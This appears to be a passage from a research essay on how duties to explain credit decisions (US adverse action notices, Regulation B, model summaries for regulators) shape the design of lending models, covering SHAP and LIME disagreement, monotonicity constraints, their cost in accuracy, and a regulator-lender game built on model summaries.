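The explanation may not have been accurate. A spokeswoman told The New York Times, in *American Express Kept a (Very) Watchful Eye on Charges* (2009), that the letters "were wrong to imply we were looking at specific merchants". If that was true, customers were objecting to something the company had not quite done. Because the cost in (b) depends on what people read, an inaccurate letter can end a rule that an accurate one would have left alone, and it can just as easily protect a rule from objections.

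How much a notice must reveal in such a case is still disputed. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (CFPB, 2023) considers a lender that cuts a credit line because of where a customer shops. It says "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and that the lender would probably have to give details such as the type of establishment, its location or the goods bought. *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023), a post on the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, objects that the CFPB seems to want more detail than Regulation B requires.

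Regulation B partly supports both sides. It accepts reasons as brief as "length of employment", but a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" is too broad. The CFPB withdrew the circular and 66 other guidance documents in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), without disputing the circular's content. A lender could now argue more easily that "purchasing history" is enough. A customer who received that reason would learn that her shopping counted against her, but would have much less to tell a newspaper than Johnson had.

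### Published descriptions as commitments

An ex ante explanation can also restrict what a lender does later. Suppose the law requires the lender's behaviour to match its published description, d. The lender may then use any rule f whose description, E(f), is d. To use any other rule, it must publish a new description or risk being caught, even if the duty to explain had no effect on the rule it chose at the start.

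Such a commitment could matter a lot in lending. In 2009 the president of Zoot, a company that supplies decision technology to banks, told The New York Times that some clients were changing their risk policies daily. The woman with the leaking roof needs a rule that lasts longer. If the bank publishes a debt limit and has to keep it, she can spend a year paying down $3,000 with some confidence that it will help.

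The strength of the commitment depends on the wording. A bank that publishes "we refuse applicants whose debts exceed 40 per cent of their income" has committed itself to that limit, whereas one that publishes "we consider your financial circumstances" can change the limit daily and could perhaps add shopping data too. A bank that wants to stay free to change its rule will prefer the vaguer wording, and an explanation requirement that accepts such wording commits the bank to very little.

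Even a precise commitment leaves the company two ways to comply. In June 2008 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued CompuCredit, which marketed credit cards to people with poor credit ratings. One card offered a limit of "up to $3,250". The FTC (2008) alleged that CompuCredit had not adequately disclosed that it would monitor purchases for the first 90 days and might use a "behavioral" scoring model to reduce the limit. According to The New York Times, purchases that could count against a customer included marriage counselling, tyre repairs and drinks in bars.

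CompuCredit settled that December and agreed to reverse fees estimated at more than $114 million, mostly to resolve other complaints about its cards. The settlement terms the FTC listed required clearer disclosure of restrictions on initial credit and prohibited misrepresentation, but did not ban behavioural scoring. CompuCredit could therefore make its description match its rule by rewriting the advertisement. It had reason to change the rule only if an honest advertisement would have driven away too many customers.

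### One explanation fits many rules

Even a carefully worded explanation is much shorter than the rule it describes. Suppose a rule uses ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant. The facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and a rule can approve or refuse each combination, so there are 2^1024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits. A refusal notice that lists one to four of the ten facts can take only 385 forms, so any one notice is compatible with an enormous number of rules.

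If two rules have the same explanation, people react to them in the same way, and the lender chooses between them on value alone. An explanation can therefore influence only the parts of a rule that it reveals. "Length of employment" is a true reason whether the lender requires two years in the job or ten, so the lender could raise the requirement from two to ten without changing its letters.

People can learn more by pooling their explanations. Johnson posted the names of the merchants he had used and hoped that other cardholders would compare them with their own. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) formally analyses a similar problem, in which a regulator sees only a summary of a model.

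### Why explanation methods disagree

Different post hoc methods can also explain the same model differently, although the notation E(f) suggests that each rule has only one explanation. Two widely used methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides a model's output among the factors by averaging what each factor adds over all the orders in which the factors could be introduced. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour around a particular case.

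*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares how LIME and SHAP rank the overall importance of factors in one credit model. The two methods share eight of their top ten factors, but home ownership, which LIME ranks first, is eleventh under SHAP. An earlier and broader comparison, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), covered six methods and eight models and found that explanations often conflicted. Of the practitioners interviewed for that study, 84 per cent said they met such conflicts in their daily work, and the researchers found no principled method among practitioners for resolving them.

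A single method can also give two different main reasons for the same refusal. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53 per cent of his revolving credit (such as credit cards). Their method explains his score by comparing him with applicants who passed. His late payments contributed most to the gap between his score and those of a broad group who had only just passed. His card use contributed most when he was compared with applicants whose payment histories were more like his and who were using 27 per cent of their credit on average. Both answers are correct, and Regulation B's commentary allows lenders to choose among comparison groups.

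Shanklin and colleagues (2026) argue that better measurement alone will not remove conflicts between tests of faithfulness. People can agree that an explanation should be accurate and still disagree about what it claims, which comparisons should test the claim and how to combine the results. Their main example is a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in adverse action notices.

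Suppose a short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, though neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure, which is related to SHAP, splits the 4 points equally between credit history and card use.

| Factor | Share of the score under the procedure | Fall in the score if only this factor is corrected |
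|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy card use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, even though correcting the card-use figure alone would help the applicant more than correcting either of those. If that figure was a clerical error, the notice would give him no reason to check it.

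Ranking factors by the last column would not always work either. Suppose a model applies a penalty when either of two faults is present, and the applicant has both. Correcting one fault leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the notice must justify the choice of ranking, and they do not propose a universal one. They are more definite about comparison groups, and favour a benchmark close to the standard for approval, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving him.

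This discretion weakens (b). In the shopping example, switching to the simpler rule costs the lender $6,000, while switching to another explanation method or comparison group may cost almost nothing and produce letters that give a less embarrassing reason first. Deployers can also deliberately construct misleading explanations. A law that prescribed the method in advance would remove some of these options, although the lender could still look for a rule that the prescribed method makes look better than it is.

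The discretion also makes the evidence harder to interpret. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) reports that across different models of credit card default in Taiwan, the strongest and weakest variables tended to keep their ranks under SHAP, while the ranks of those in the middle varied. A lender that updates its model may therefore start giving different reasons while refusing mostly the same people. If researchers found that the reasons in refusal letters had changed, they would still have to check whether the decisions had.

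However, a demand for consistent explanations could change the model itself. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. If a regulator accepted only models on which the methods agreed, developers would have to build different models, which is a case of (a).

### Explaining a rule and justifying it

A reader who fully understands a rule may still be unable to tell whether it is a good one. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish two problems that people often confuse. A model is *inscrutable* if people cannot follow how it works even when they can inspect it, and *nonintuitive* if they can follow it but cannot see why the patterns it relies on should hold. Describing the model addresses inscrutability by showing what the rules are, but justifying it requires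 explaining why those are the rules. Selbst and Barocas argue that US credit notices, the GDPR and the technical methods for explaining models deal almost entirely with inscrutability.

People usually judge a rule from its description by intuition, and sometimes this works well. Selbst and Barocas describe a model for predicting pneumonia complications that had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Anyone with medical knowledge could see that something was wrong. Asthma patients had done better because they noticed breathing trouble early, went to hospital sooner and received faster treatment. But if the model had relied on skin cancer instead, a doctor could not easily have said whether the pattern was an error or a discovery. It is just as hard to judge a finding that employees who install their own web browser stay longer in their jobs. An employer could explain a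 hiring rule based on browsers in one sentence, but a rejected applicant would still not know whether to accept the rule.

The drawback in (b) therefore depends on how a factor looks to the people who read about it. A strange factor can cause an outcry even if it predicts well, while a familiar one such as "time in residence" attracts little attention even when it does harm. American Express said that its use of shopping patterns had confused customers, but did not say that the patterns had failed to predict defaults.

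Some legal scholars would restrict nonintuitive rules. Pauline Kim proposed that a model with a discriminatory effect should be illegal if nobody can sensibly explain why its factors predict the outcome. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich suggested a similar presumption, which the employer or lender could rebut. Selbst and Barocas object that such limits would throw out valid but unintuitive patterns, and that finding patterns beyond human intuition is much of the point of machine learning. They would rather have developers document how they built a model and why they made their choices. A regulator could then judge the model by something better than intuition, but only if somebody has the authority and time to read the documentation.

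The US Federal Reserve has also advised lenders to use factors with a "nexus" to creditworthiness. Selbst and Barocas point out that this advice came from the law on discriminatory effects, not the duty to send notices. Now that the CFPB has removed the effects test from Regulation B, lenders have less reason to use only factors that make intuitive sense.

### Where a change could come from

Under (a), the limit can apply during development, if developers must choose a model that people can read or constrain it so that, for example, a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. It can also apply once the model is finished, if a regulator or internal reviewer can block its release after examining an explanation.

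Under (b), staff who see the explanation can react by overruling the model. Refused applicants can correct their files, change their behaviour or complain, and courts and regulators can demand an explanation and penalise what they find.

Language models that write out their reasons before answering do not fit neatly under either heading, because the notation treats the decision rule f as complete before anyone produces its explanation, E(f). If the written reasons influence the answer, requiring them changes f directly, even if every explanation is allowed and nobody reads the reasons. The same could be true of a loan officer who must write down her reasons before deciding.

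## Building models whose decisions can be explained

American consumer credit is the best place to look for an effect of explanation requirements on model design, because lenders there have had to give reasons for refusing a loan for about fifty years. A lender can build a model that makes the reasons easy to find, or build whichever model predicts best and calculate the reasons afterwards. Only the first approach changes who gets a loan, because the second explains decisions the model has already made.

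### Reasons from a scorecard

The traditional model is a points table, which lenders call a scorecard. Developers divide each characteristic into bands and compare how common each band is among past borrowers who defaulted and those who repaid. Suppose 30 per cent of defaulters but 10 per cent of those who repaid were using most of their credit limit. As Sudjianto and Burakov explain, that band gets a "weight of evidence", here ln(0.30/0.10), or about 1.1. A regression then sets how much each characteristic counts, allowing for its overlap with the others, and the lender rescales the results into points.

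Every applicant in the same band gets the same points. Miller (2020), in *Explainable AI in practice*, a presentation for the credit bureau Equifax, shows a characteristic whose four bands are worth 0, 40, 60 and 75 points. Because the score is a sum, the lender can explain a refusal by subtracting the applicant's points on each characteristic from those of a reference applicant. It then ranks the differences and prints *reason codes* for the largest, which are standard phrases such as "credit utilization too high".

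Suppose the pass mark is 140 and an applicant scores 120.

| Characteristic | Applicant | Maximum | Average of applicants at the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 60 | 75 | 45 |
| Card use | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Age of oldest account | 10 | 70 | 25 |
| Recent credit applications | 30 | 35 | 30 |
| Total | 120 | 240 | 140 |

Compared with the maximum, the applicant loses the most points on the age of his oldest account (60), then on card use (40). Compared with people at the pass mark, he loses the most on card use (20), then on account age (15). Regulation B's commentary suggests comparing him with applicants who just passed or with the average applicant. Some lenders use the maximum instead, which means they don't have to redo the comparison whenever the pass mark changes. The choice of comparison changes which reason the letter lists first, but not his score of 120.

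### Reasons from boosted trees

Many newer credit models use decision trees. A tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions and makes the same prediction for everyone who gives the same answers. *Gradient boosting* builds trees one after another, each correcting errors left by those before it, and adds up their predictions. XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting program, can build a single model from thousands of trees.

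In such a model the effect of one fact can depend on another. A late payment on a card that someone hardly uses may be a much weaker warning than a late payment on a card she uses constantly. "Late payment" then has no fixed number of points to subtract. Suppose a model gives these risk scores, where higher is worse:

| Late payments | Card use | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | 1.0 |
| Recent | Low | 2.0 |
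| None | Heavy | 1.5 |
| Recent | Heavy | 4.0 |

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who has late payments and heavy card use, and compares her with someone who has neither. Late payments add 1.0 to the risk score if card use is low and 2.5 if it is heavy. Their Shapley value, the quantity that SHAP estimates, is the average of the two, 1.75. Heavy card use adds 0.5 without late payments and 2.0 with them, so its Shapley value is 1.25. The two values add up to the whole 3.0 gap between the two people's scores. The refusal letter lists late payments first because their value is larger.

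*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) extends this arithmetic to any number of characteristics. Ten characteristics require 1,024 evaluations of the model, one for each way of mixing the two people's data, and twenty require about a million. The researchers, who worked at Wells Fargo, tried the method on simulated credit card data with a refusal threshold of 25 per cent. One refused applicant had a predicted default risk of 29 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for the reference. A short credit history explained about 60 per cent of the gap (measured in log-odds), and recent credit inquiries explained most of the rest.

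Lenders still have to turn these numbers into a letter. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) gives the example of an applicant whose four largest contributions all come from late card payments, counted by type of card and by period. A letter listing the top four would give the same reason four times. If the lender first adds up related contributions, the letter lists four different reasons: late payments (0.7), heavy use of available credit (0.2), unsecured debts (0.1) and a recent bankruptcy (0.1).

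FinRegLab also describes a way to check the reasons a lender gives. The lender replaces the applicant's late-payment data with those of a randomly chosen good applicant, runs the model again, and sees whether the score improves and late payments drop down the list of reasons. This can expose a bad explanation, although related characteristics may carry some of the same information and make the result less clear.

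Listing the most important factors in a decision has become standard practice among US lenders, partly because it is simple, according to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024). The listing, like any refinement of it, starts with a finished model. Better Shapley estimates, sensible grouping of factors and clearer wording can greatly improve the letter sent to rejected applicants, but they don't change who is rejected.

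### What lenders change in the model itself

FinRegLab, a US research nonprofit, based its April 2026 framework on discussions with banks in a working group. The group was part of a programme of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator. The framework mainly reflects large banks that build their own models, and it gives no count of how many banks follow each practice.

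Some lenders and score developers severely limit a model's complexity so that people can explain it. They may restrict the number of questions in each tree or the number of inputs that can combine. Others allow more complexity and use post hoc methods to find out what the model has learned. Most do some of each. FinRegLab notes that limits on a model's structure affect how well it predicts, while post hoc tools do not.

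The late-payment example shows how limiting a model's structure can change who is approved. If each tree can split only once, the boosted model becomes a sum of separate effects, much like a scorecard, and the lender can again find reasons by subtraction. But a sum cannot reproduce the four risk scores in the table. If the four groups are equally common, the least-squares fit is about 0.6, 2.4, 1.9 and 3.6. A lender that refuses anyone above 2.2 would approve people with late payments and low card use under the original model, which scores them 2.0, but refuse them under the simpler model, which scores them 2.4.

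FinRegLab reports several design choices that lenders make with notices in mind:

- If a plot shows risk falling, rising and falling again as some variable increases, the lender may force the model to treat the relationship as running one way, so that the letter can state a direction.
- If both too little and too much credit raise risk, the lender may bring in another variable to capture the opposite trend. It can then tell one person "too few credit lines" and another "too many".
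- Some lenders leave out ratios such as debt to income, because a bad ratio doesn't tell the applicant which half of it is the problem, and because the two figures may come from different records.

These choices differ in how much they alter decisions. A tree model that receives debt and income separately can learn something close to their ratio, so dropping the ratio may change few outcomes. Forcing a relationship to run one way stops the model from using a pattern it would otherwise have used.

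The notice duty doesn't strictly require any of them. A lender may list "number of credit lines" without saying whether the applicant has too many or too few. FinRegLab says lenders add a direction because customers find it useful and because clearer letters can reduce complaints. The duty gives lenders a reason to think about what to put in a letter, and some then do more than the law requires.

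### Monotonicity constraints

A *monotonicity constraint* fixes the direction in which a characteristic may move the score. If a lender applies one to the number of missed payments, an applicant with three can never have a lower predicted risk than an otherwise identical applicant with two. In symbols, if r(x) is the predicted risk for data x, then r(x) ≤ r(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in characteristic k and xₖ < x′ₖ.

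Without the constraint, a model can easily learn the opposite. If only a few people in the training data missed exactly five payments, and most of them happened to repay, the model may treat five as safer than four. A letter telling someone with four missed payments that she has too many would then be misleading, since a fifth would have helped her.

Tree programs enforce the constraint while they build each tree. Suppose the program tests a split between applicants who have missed more than four payments and everyone else, and the first group has the lower default rate. The program rejects the split, however much accuracy it would add. Suppose it then accepts a split between applicants who have missed no payments and those who have missed any, with predicted risks of 5 per cent and 11 per cent. Later splits within those groups could still undo the ordering, so the program also limits the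 predictions further down the tree. It might use the midpoint, 8 per cent, as a ceiling for the first group and a floor for the second. Since no tree lowers the predicted risk as missed payments increase, their sum doesn't either.

Koklev (2025) explains in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* that XGBoost and a similar program, LightGBM, restrict questions and bound predictions in this way. A third program, CatBoost, also adjusts the predictions after each round of boosting to preserve the ordering.

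Neural networks need a different procedure. *Optimizing neural networks for generating analytical or predictive outputs*, an Equifax patent by Jordan, McBurnett and Turner (2021), describes a system that repeatedly changes the number of nodes, the number of layers or the input variables until each input moves the score in only one direction. The system then generates an adverse action code for each input.

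The constraint makes the direction of an input's effect on the score reliable, but the model may still contain thousands of trees, and its developers still need a post hoc method to rank the reasons for a decision. The constraint also allows an improvement in an input to leave the score unchanged.

### What the constraints cost in accuracy

Researchers usually measure the loss in predictive performance with AUC, short for "area under the curve". AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, counting ties as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and one that ranks every defaulter above every borrower who repaid scores 1.

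Koklev, an independent researcher, compared constrained and unconstrained models on five public datasets, using XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Each pair of models had the same training and test data and the same range of settings, so a constrained model could not look worse only because it was tested on a harder sample. Koklev expressed the drop in AUC as a percentage of the unconstrained model's AUC.

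| Dataset | Training records | Variables constrained | Average AUC loss | Range across the three programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | −0.5% to 1.1% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 2.0% to 2.9% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit (consumer loans) | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.2% |
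| Lending Club (online personal loans) | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% to 0.1% |

The largest loss, 2.9 per cent, would lower an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.78. On the two largest datasets, the loss was 0.2 per cent or less, and sometimes too small to distinguish from zero. The German figures are too uncertain to show a gain or a loss because the test set had only 300 records.

Constraints had little effect on performance in the two largest datasets, but these also have the fewest variables. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of size from that of simplicity, and the result may not hold for every large lender. FinRegLab says lenders' machine learning models may use dozens, hundreds or even thousands of variables. In that respect they are more like the Polish data, where constraints reduced performance most. They also worsened the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted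 probabilities, by 12.9 per cent on that data. This error would matter to a lender that sets interest rates from predicted probabilities, even if the ranking of borrowers hardly changed.

Constraints can also improve a model by stopping it from learning chance patterns in the training data. Nair and colleagues' constrained neural network did slightly worse than an unconstrained one on its training data (0.807 against 0.810) but better on new data (0.797 against 0.787). This was one test on simulated customers, and the two networks also differed in size and settings. A lender with this result would still have reason to choose the constrained model, even if it never had to explain a refusal.

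None of these figures measures how many decisions changed. AUC can stay the same while a constraint moves some applicants up the ranking and an equal number of similar applicants down. Some of them would then be approved instead of refused, or refused instead of approved, and the lender would see no loss of accuracy.

### Who gains and who loses

In *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (2025), Alonso-Robisco, Carbo, de Haro and colleagues trained XGBoost on Lending Club data with and without monotonicity constraints, and compared the predicted default risk for each borrower. The constraints pushed predictions towards the average. Predicted risk fell more for people who defaulted than for people who repaid, which the researchers say would explain why the constrained model performed worse. They conclude that the constraints would not, in principle, harm access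 to credit.

Whether that is right depends on the highest risk a lender will accept. Suppose the average predicted risk is 20 per cent and the constraint moves every prediction a tenth of the way towards it. A borrower at 26 per cent drops to 25.4, so a lender with a limit of 25.5 now approves her. But a borrower at 14 per cent rises to 14.6, so a lender with a limit of 14.5 now refuses him. A lender with a limit below the average would refuse more people after the change, and one with a limit above it would refuse fewer. If a lender instead approves a fixed share of applicants, a uniform shift changes nobody's outcome, because everyone keeps the same place in the ranking. Only the uneven part of the shift would then affect who is approved, and in this study it favoured people who went on to default.

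Some of those people might have been better off being refused than getting a loan they couldn't repay. The data also come from loans that Lending Club made, so they provide little information about the applicants it turned away, who are most concerned with access.

The study also found that the two models relied on a similar range of variables. The constraint could therefore change some decisions without much changing the usual list of reasons, so anyone who read only the letters might conclude that the lender had changed nothing.

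### Should lenders stop explaining complex models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black-box models and use interpretable ones instead. In Rudin's view, an explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. Rudin also disputes that accuracy requires a black box. Koklev notes that Rudin's work reviews several cases in which interpretable models match or beat opaque ones when their developers make good use of existing knowledge of the subject.

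Lenders' experience supports the warning about explanations. Some early users of machine learning took the reasons for their credit decisions from a simpler model that imitated the real one. FinRegLab now says lenders should not use such proxies for adverse action notices, because a proxy cannot accurately measure what matters in the original model. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) also found that a proxy produced illogical explanations, although its comparison favours Equifax's own constrained networks.

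These objections are weaker against Shapley methods, which query the actual model. For one applicant, they can divide the gap between her score and the reference score exactly among the model's inputs. This explanation is still incomplete because it doesn't show how the model would treat different data, but a refusal letter has room for only about four reasons anyway.

Another reply is that "interpretable" doesn't describe a single property. Zachary Lipton, whose 2018 critique Koklev cites, pointed out that different people need different things from a model. A regulator may want to know that missed payments always count against an applicant, while the applicant wants to know why this lender refused her. FinRegLab adds that models sold as inherently interpretable can still involve complex mathematics. Even scorecards, which lenders have used for decades, have critics. Nair and colleagues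 object to models that sort people into bands, because two almost identical applicants can fall on either side of a boundary and receive quite different scores. They argue that a lender cannot sensibly explain the difference.

Simple models can also hurt applicants if they predict less well. FinRegLab reports that about a quarter of US adults have little or no traditional credit history and that lenders struggle to assess them with traditional models. A more flexible model may identify those likely to repay. But this argument favors complex models only where they outperform good interpretable ones, and Koklev's results suggest that the difference is sometimes tiny.

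A much stricter standard of explanation reduces performance more. In *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, Walter Zhang requires the entire decision rule to fit into one sentence that a sales representative could say aloud. Zhang used data on 176,961 households from an experiment in which a retailer mailed a $10 discount to some of them, chosen at random. The best three-clause rule targeted customers who had spent heavily at Christmas but not in spring, and those who had spent less than average in the previous year's holiday promotion.

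That rule earned 23 cents (7.5 per cent) less per customer than the best black-box rule, but 38 cents more per customer than sending the discount to everyone. It didn't systematically mail too many people or too few, but it missed differences between customers that the black-box rule captured. Requiring an explanation would therefore have changed which households received the discount as well as the retailer's profit.

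Zhang's results partly support Rudin. Learning the sentence directly from the data was more profitable than training a black box and then reducing it to a sentence, so a firm that needs a simple rule should look for one from the start. But the 7.5 per cent also shows that using a simple enough rule can cost a firm a significant amount of money.

Zhang suggests that the cost might tempt a firm to break the law. At 23 cents per customer, a firm with 10 million customers would spend $2.3 million a month on complying, while a $20 million fine with a 10 per cent chance of enforcement has an expected cost of $2 million. The calculation assumes a strict reading of the GDPR. The CJEU's 2025 ruling obliges companies to explain the procedure they applied, but not to choose one that can be explained in a sentence. The 7.5 per cent is better read as the cost of a stricter law than Europe's. It also comes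 from retail discounts, where customers differ in other ways than borrowers do, so it can't be assumed to apply to lending.

### Is the notice duty the cause?

Equifax provides the most direct evidence that a duty to explain has shaped credit models. In *How Neural Network Models Put Financial Services Within Reach*, it says that neural networks could not supply the reason codes lenders needed, and that its data scientists solved the problem by constraining the networks. Equifax (2018) announced that it had introduced the technology to customers that March. If this account is right, the notice duty first kept neural networks out of credit scoring and then determined which kind lenders adopted. However, Equifax was selling the product and had an incentive to present it as the solution to a legal problem.

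The pressure on lenders to constrain their models has probably weakened. Lenders can now use post hoc methods to explain neural networks and boosted trees, and FinRegLab reports that some do so for their notices. As these methods improve, lenders can more easily meet the duty to explain decisions without changing the model. A lender that still chooses a constrained model may have other reasons.

Bank supervision is one of them. US guidance on model risk, dating from 2011, expects banks to show that their models are conceptually sound. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026) describes a monotone relationship between exposure and risk as a standard way to meet that expectation, though regulators don't require it for every input. FinRegLab says validators at some banks compare a complex model with a simpler one and ask whether the extra complexity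 is worth it. They would ask this even if applicants never received a letter.

Banks also worry about overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in its training data and then performs badly on new applicants. Each extra variable needs checking and maintenance. Banks also keep using scorecards partly out of habit, since bank staff and examiners already know how to review them.

Comparing types of lender gives a rough idea of how much these other pressures matter. According to FinRegLab, banks tend to prefer models with fewer variables, while nonbank lenders may be more likely to use thousands. Both have to send adverse action notices, so the notice duty alone cannot explain the difference. Closer supervision of banks is a plausible reason for it. Supervision may also make banks take the notice duty more seriously, because an examiner is more likely to read their letters. In that case,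 the notice duty would also contribute to the difference.

A comparison within firms suggests that explanation requirements may affect where lenders use machine learning. US financial institutions began using it for tasks such as fraud detection several decades ago, but adopted it more slowly for deciding on loans. Declining a suspicious card payment doesn't generally require an adverse action notice, whereas refusing a loan does. FinRegLab attributes the slow adoption to both regulatory and technical considerations. Discrimination law and the cost of a bad loan may have mattered as much as the notice requirement.

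A better test would compare lenders' models before and after a duty to give reasons took effect, or in similar countries with and without one. There appears to be no such study. The 1976 act would be a poor case to study because it also extended the ban on discrimination. Comparing countries is difficult when the same companies sell their methods across borders. Equifax, for instance, presented its constrained networks using British credit data and cited guidance on the GDPR.

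Some lenders and score developers have altered their models to write better refusal letters, and such alterations can change who gets a loan. Nobody has shown how many decisions changed or what these lenders would have built without the duty to explain refusals. When a constraint on a model barely reduces its accuracy, a lender could adopt it because of even a weak duty, but could also adopt it because a risk manager is cautious.

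Banks that already build a simple benchmark alongside each complex model could count the applicants whom one would approve and the other would refuse. The count would show how many decisions depend on the choice of model. To learn how many of those decisions the notice duty had changed, the banks would also need to record why they chose the model they did.

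## Approving models on the basis of their explanations

The lenders described so far chose their own models and explained the results to applicants. A regulator could instead ask for an explanation of the finished model before the lender uses it, and reject the model if the explanation shows something unacceptable. This is the clearest case of (a), where the law limits which decision rules a lender can choose. But a regulator can't read thousands of decision trees any more easily than an applicant can, so it has to judge the model by a summary.

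### A regulator that sees only a summary

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, the economists Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess model this as a game between a lender and a regulator. The lender wants the most accurate predictions of repayment it can get. The regulator cares about accuracy too, but it may also want a smaller gap between the scores of minority and other applicants. The game has three steps:

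1. The regulator chooses a few variables and decides what a summary of the model in terms of those variables must look like.
2. The lender trains any model it likes, however complex, provided that its summary meets the requirement.
3. The lender scores applicants with that model.

The summary is a linear regression of the model's scores on the chosen variables. It consists of a constant and one number for each variable, which describes how scores tend to change with that variable. Many models share the same summary. The economists prove that the lender does best by adopting the regulator's numbers for the part the summary covers and leaving the rest of its model unchanged.

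Suppose a model uses only two facts about applicants to a city bank: whether they have made late payments and whether they live in the north of the city. Half of the applicants have made late payments and a fifth live in the north, and the two facts are unrelated. The bank approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 90 per cent.

| | Lives elsewhere | Lives in the north |
|---|---|---|
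| No late payments | 96% | 86% |
| Late payments | 76% | 66% |

A *general-purpose summary* uses the variables that account for most of the variation in scores. Here it would use late payments, which lower the score by 20 points and account for 86 per cent of the variance. The regulator would learn nothing about the north from this number, because it would still be 20 if the model added ten points for living there instead of subtracting ten.

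A *targeted summary* uses the variables that best reveal what the regulator is worried about. If the regulator objects to the penalty for living in the north, it can summarise the model by address and require the difference between north and south to be zero, with the average score unchanged. The bank would then give 94 per cent to everyone without late payments and 74 per cent to everyone with them. People in the north with no late payments, a tenth of all applicants, would now get loans.

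A targeted summary can still miss a problem. Suppose the bank still gives people elsewhere 94 per cent without late payments and 74 per cent with them, but gives people in the north 89 and 79 per cent. The average is 84 per cent in both areas, so the summary shows no difference, yet nobody in the north reaches 90. The lender in the economists' model would build such a rule only if it predicted repayment well, but a lender with another motive might look for one.

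### When to insist on a transparent model

The regulator could instead allow only models simple enough to read in full. It would then control the entire rule, but the lender would have to give up every pattern that a simple model can't represent.

To compare the two policies, let L(x) be the score the lender would like to give an applicant with data x, and R(x) the score the regulator would like. Let s be the few variables in the summary or the simple model, which need not be the same in both. The regulator does better by allowing complex models if

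average of (L(x) − R(x) − b·s)² < average of (R(x) − c·s)²,

where the weights b and c make each average as small as possible.

The left side measures the disagreement that remains after the regulator has used the summary to remove what it can. The right side measures how far the best simple rule falls short of what the regulator wants. If the remaining disagreement is typically 3 points and the simple rule typically misses by 8, the regulator should allow a complex model, since 3² = 9 is less than 8² = 64. If the figures are 10 and 2, it should insist on a simple model.

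Requiring transparency is therefore best when the lender and the regulator disagree sharply about something the summary doesn't capture, or when a simple model can do nearly everything the regulator wants. It is wasteful when the lender and the regulator mostly agree, or when a short summary captures their disagreement and a simple model would predict much worse.

Forcing a model to be simple can even create a conflict between its vendor and its buyer. Suppose a hospital buys a screening model from a vendor whose own patients are younger than the hospital's, and both agree about how symptoms relate to disease. A flexible model with enough data can be accurate for both young and old patients, which suits both parties. A simple model has to trade accuracy for one group against accuracy for the other, and the vendor would favour the young.

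If the regulator wants a smaller gap between groups, its disagreement with the lender over an applicant depends on how likely that applicant is to belong to the minority group. The summary should then use the variables that best predict group membership, even if they predict repayment poorly. If the regulator can observe membership directly, it should compare the groups' scores. That comparison is an explanation in the economists' sense, but it is closer to a test result than to a reason a refused applicant would recognise.

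### A simulation with real credit files

The economists tested both kinds of summary on American credit bureau data. They trained boosted trees on over 500 features of more than 200,000 borrowers, and calculated what a lender would do under various restrictions. The simulated lender approved anyone with a predicted chance of repayment of at least 85 per cent. Each summary and the simple model, a linear regression, used five variables.

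With no restriction, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. A requirement on the general-purpose summary reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and a requirement on the targeted summary reduced it almost to zero. The latest version of *Unpacking the Black Box*, from May 2024, reports these figures, and an earlier version gives more detail:

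| Model | Approval gap (points) | Gap in average predicted repayment (points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, unrestricted | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.093 |
| Complex, general-purpose summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted summary | about 0 | 4.0 | 0.103 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.110 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.114 |

The last column is the Brier score, which is lower for better predictions. A model that predicted the average repayment rate for everyone would score about 0.13.

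The two summaries led the regulator to look at different variables. The general-purpose one included the share of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue, and the regulator's requirement nearly halved the weight on that variable. The targeted one included the person's average credit card limit, which reflects how much credit lenders have been willing to give her more than it reflects past trouble with debt.

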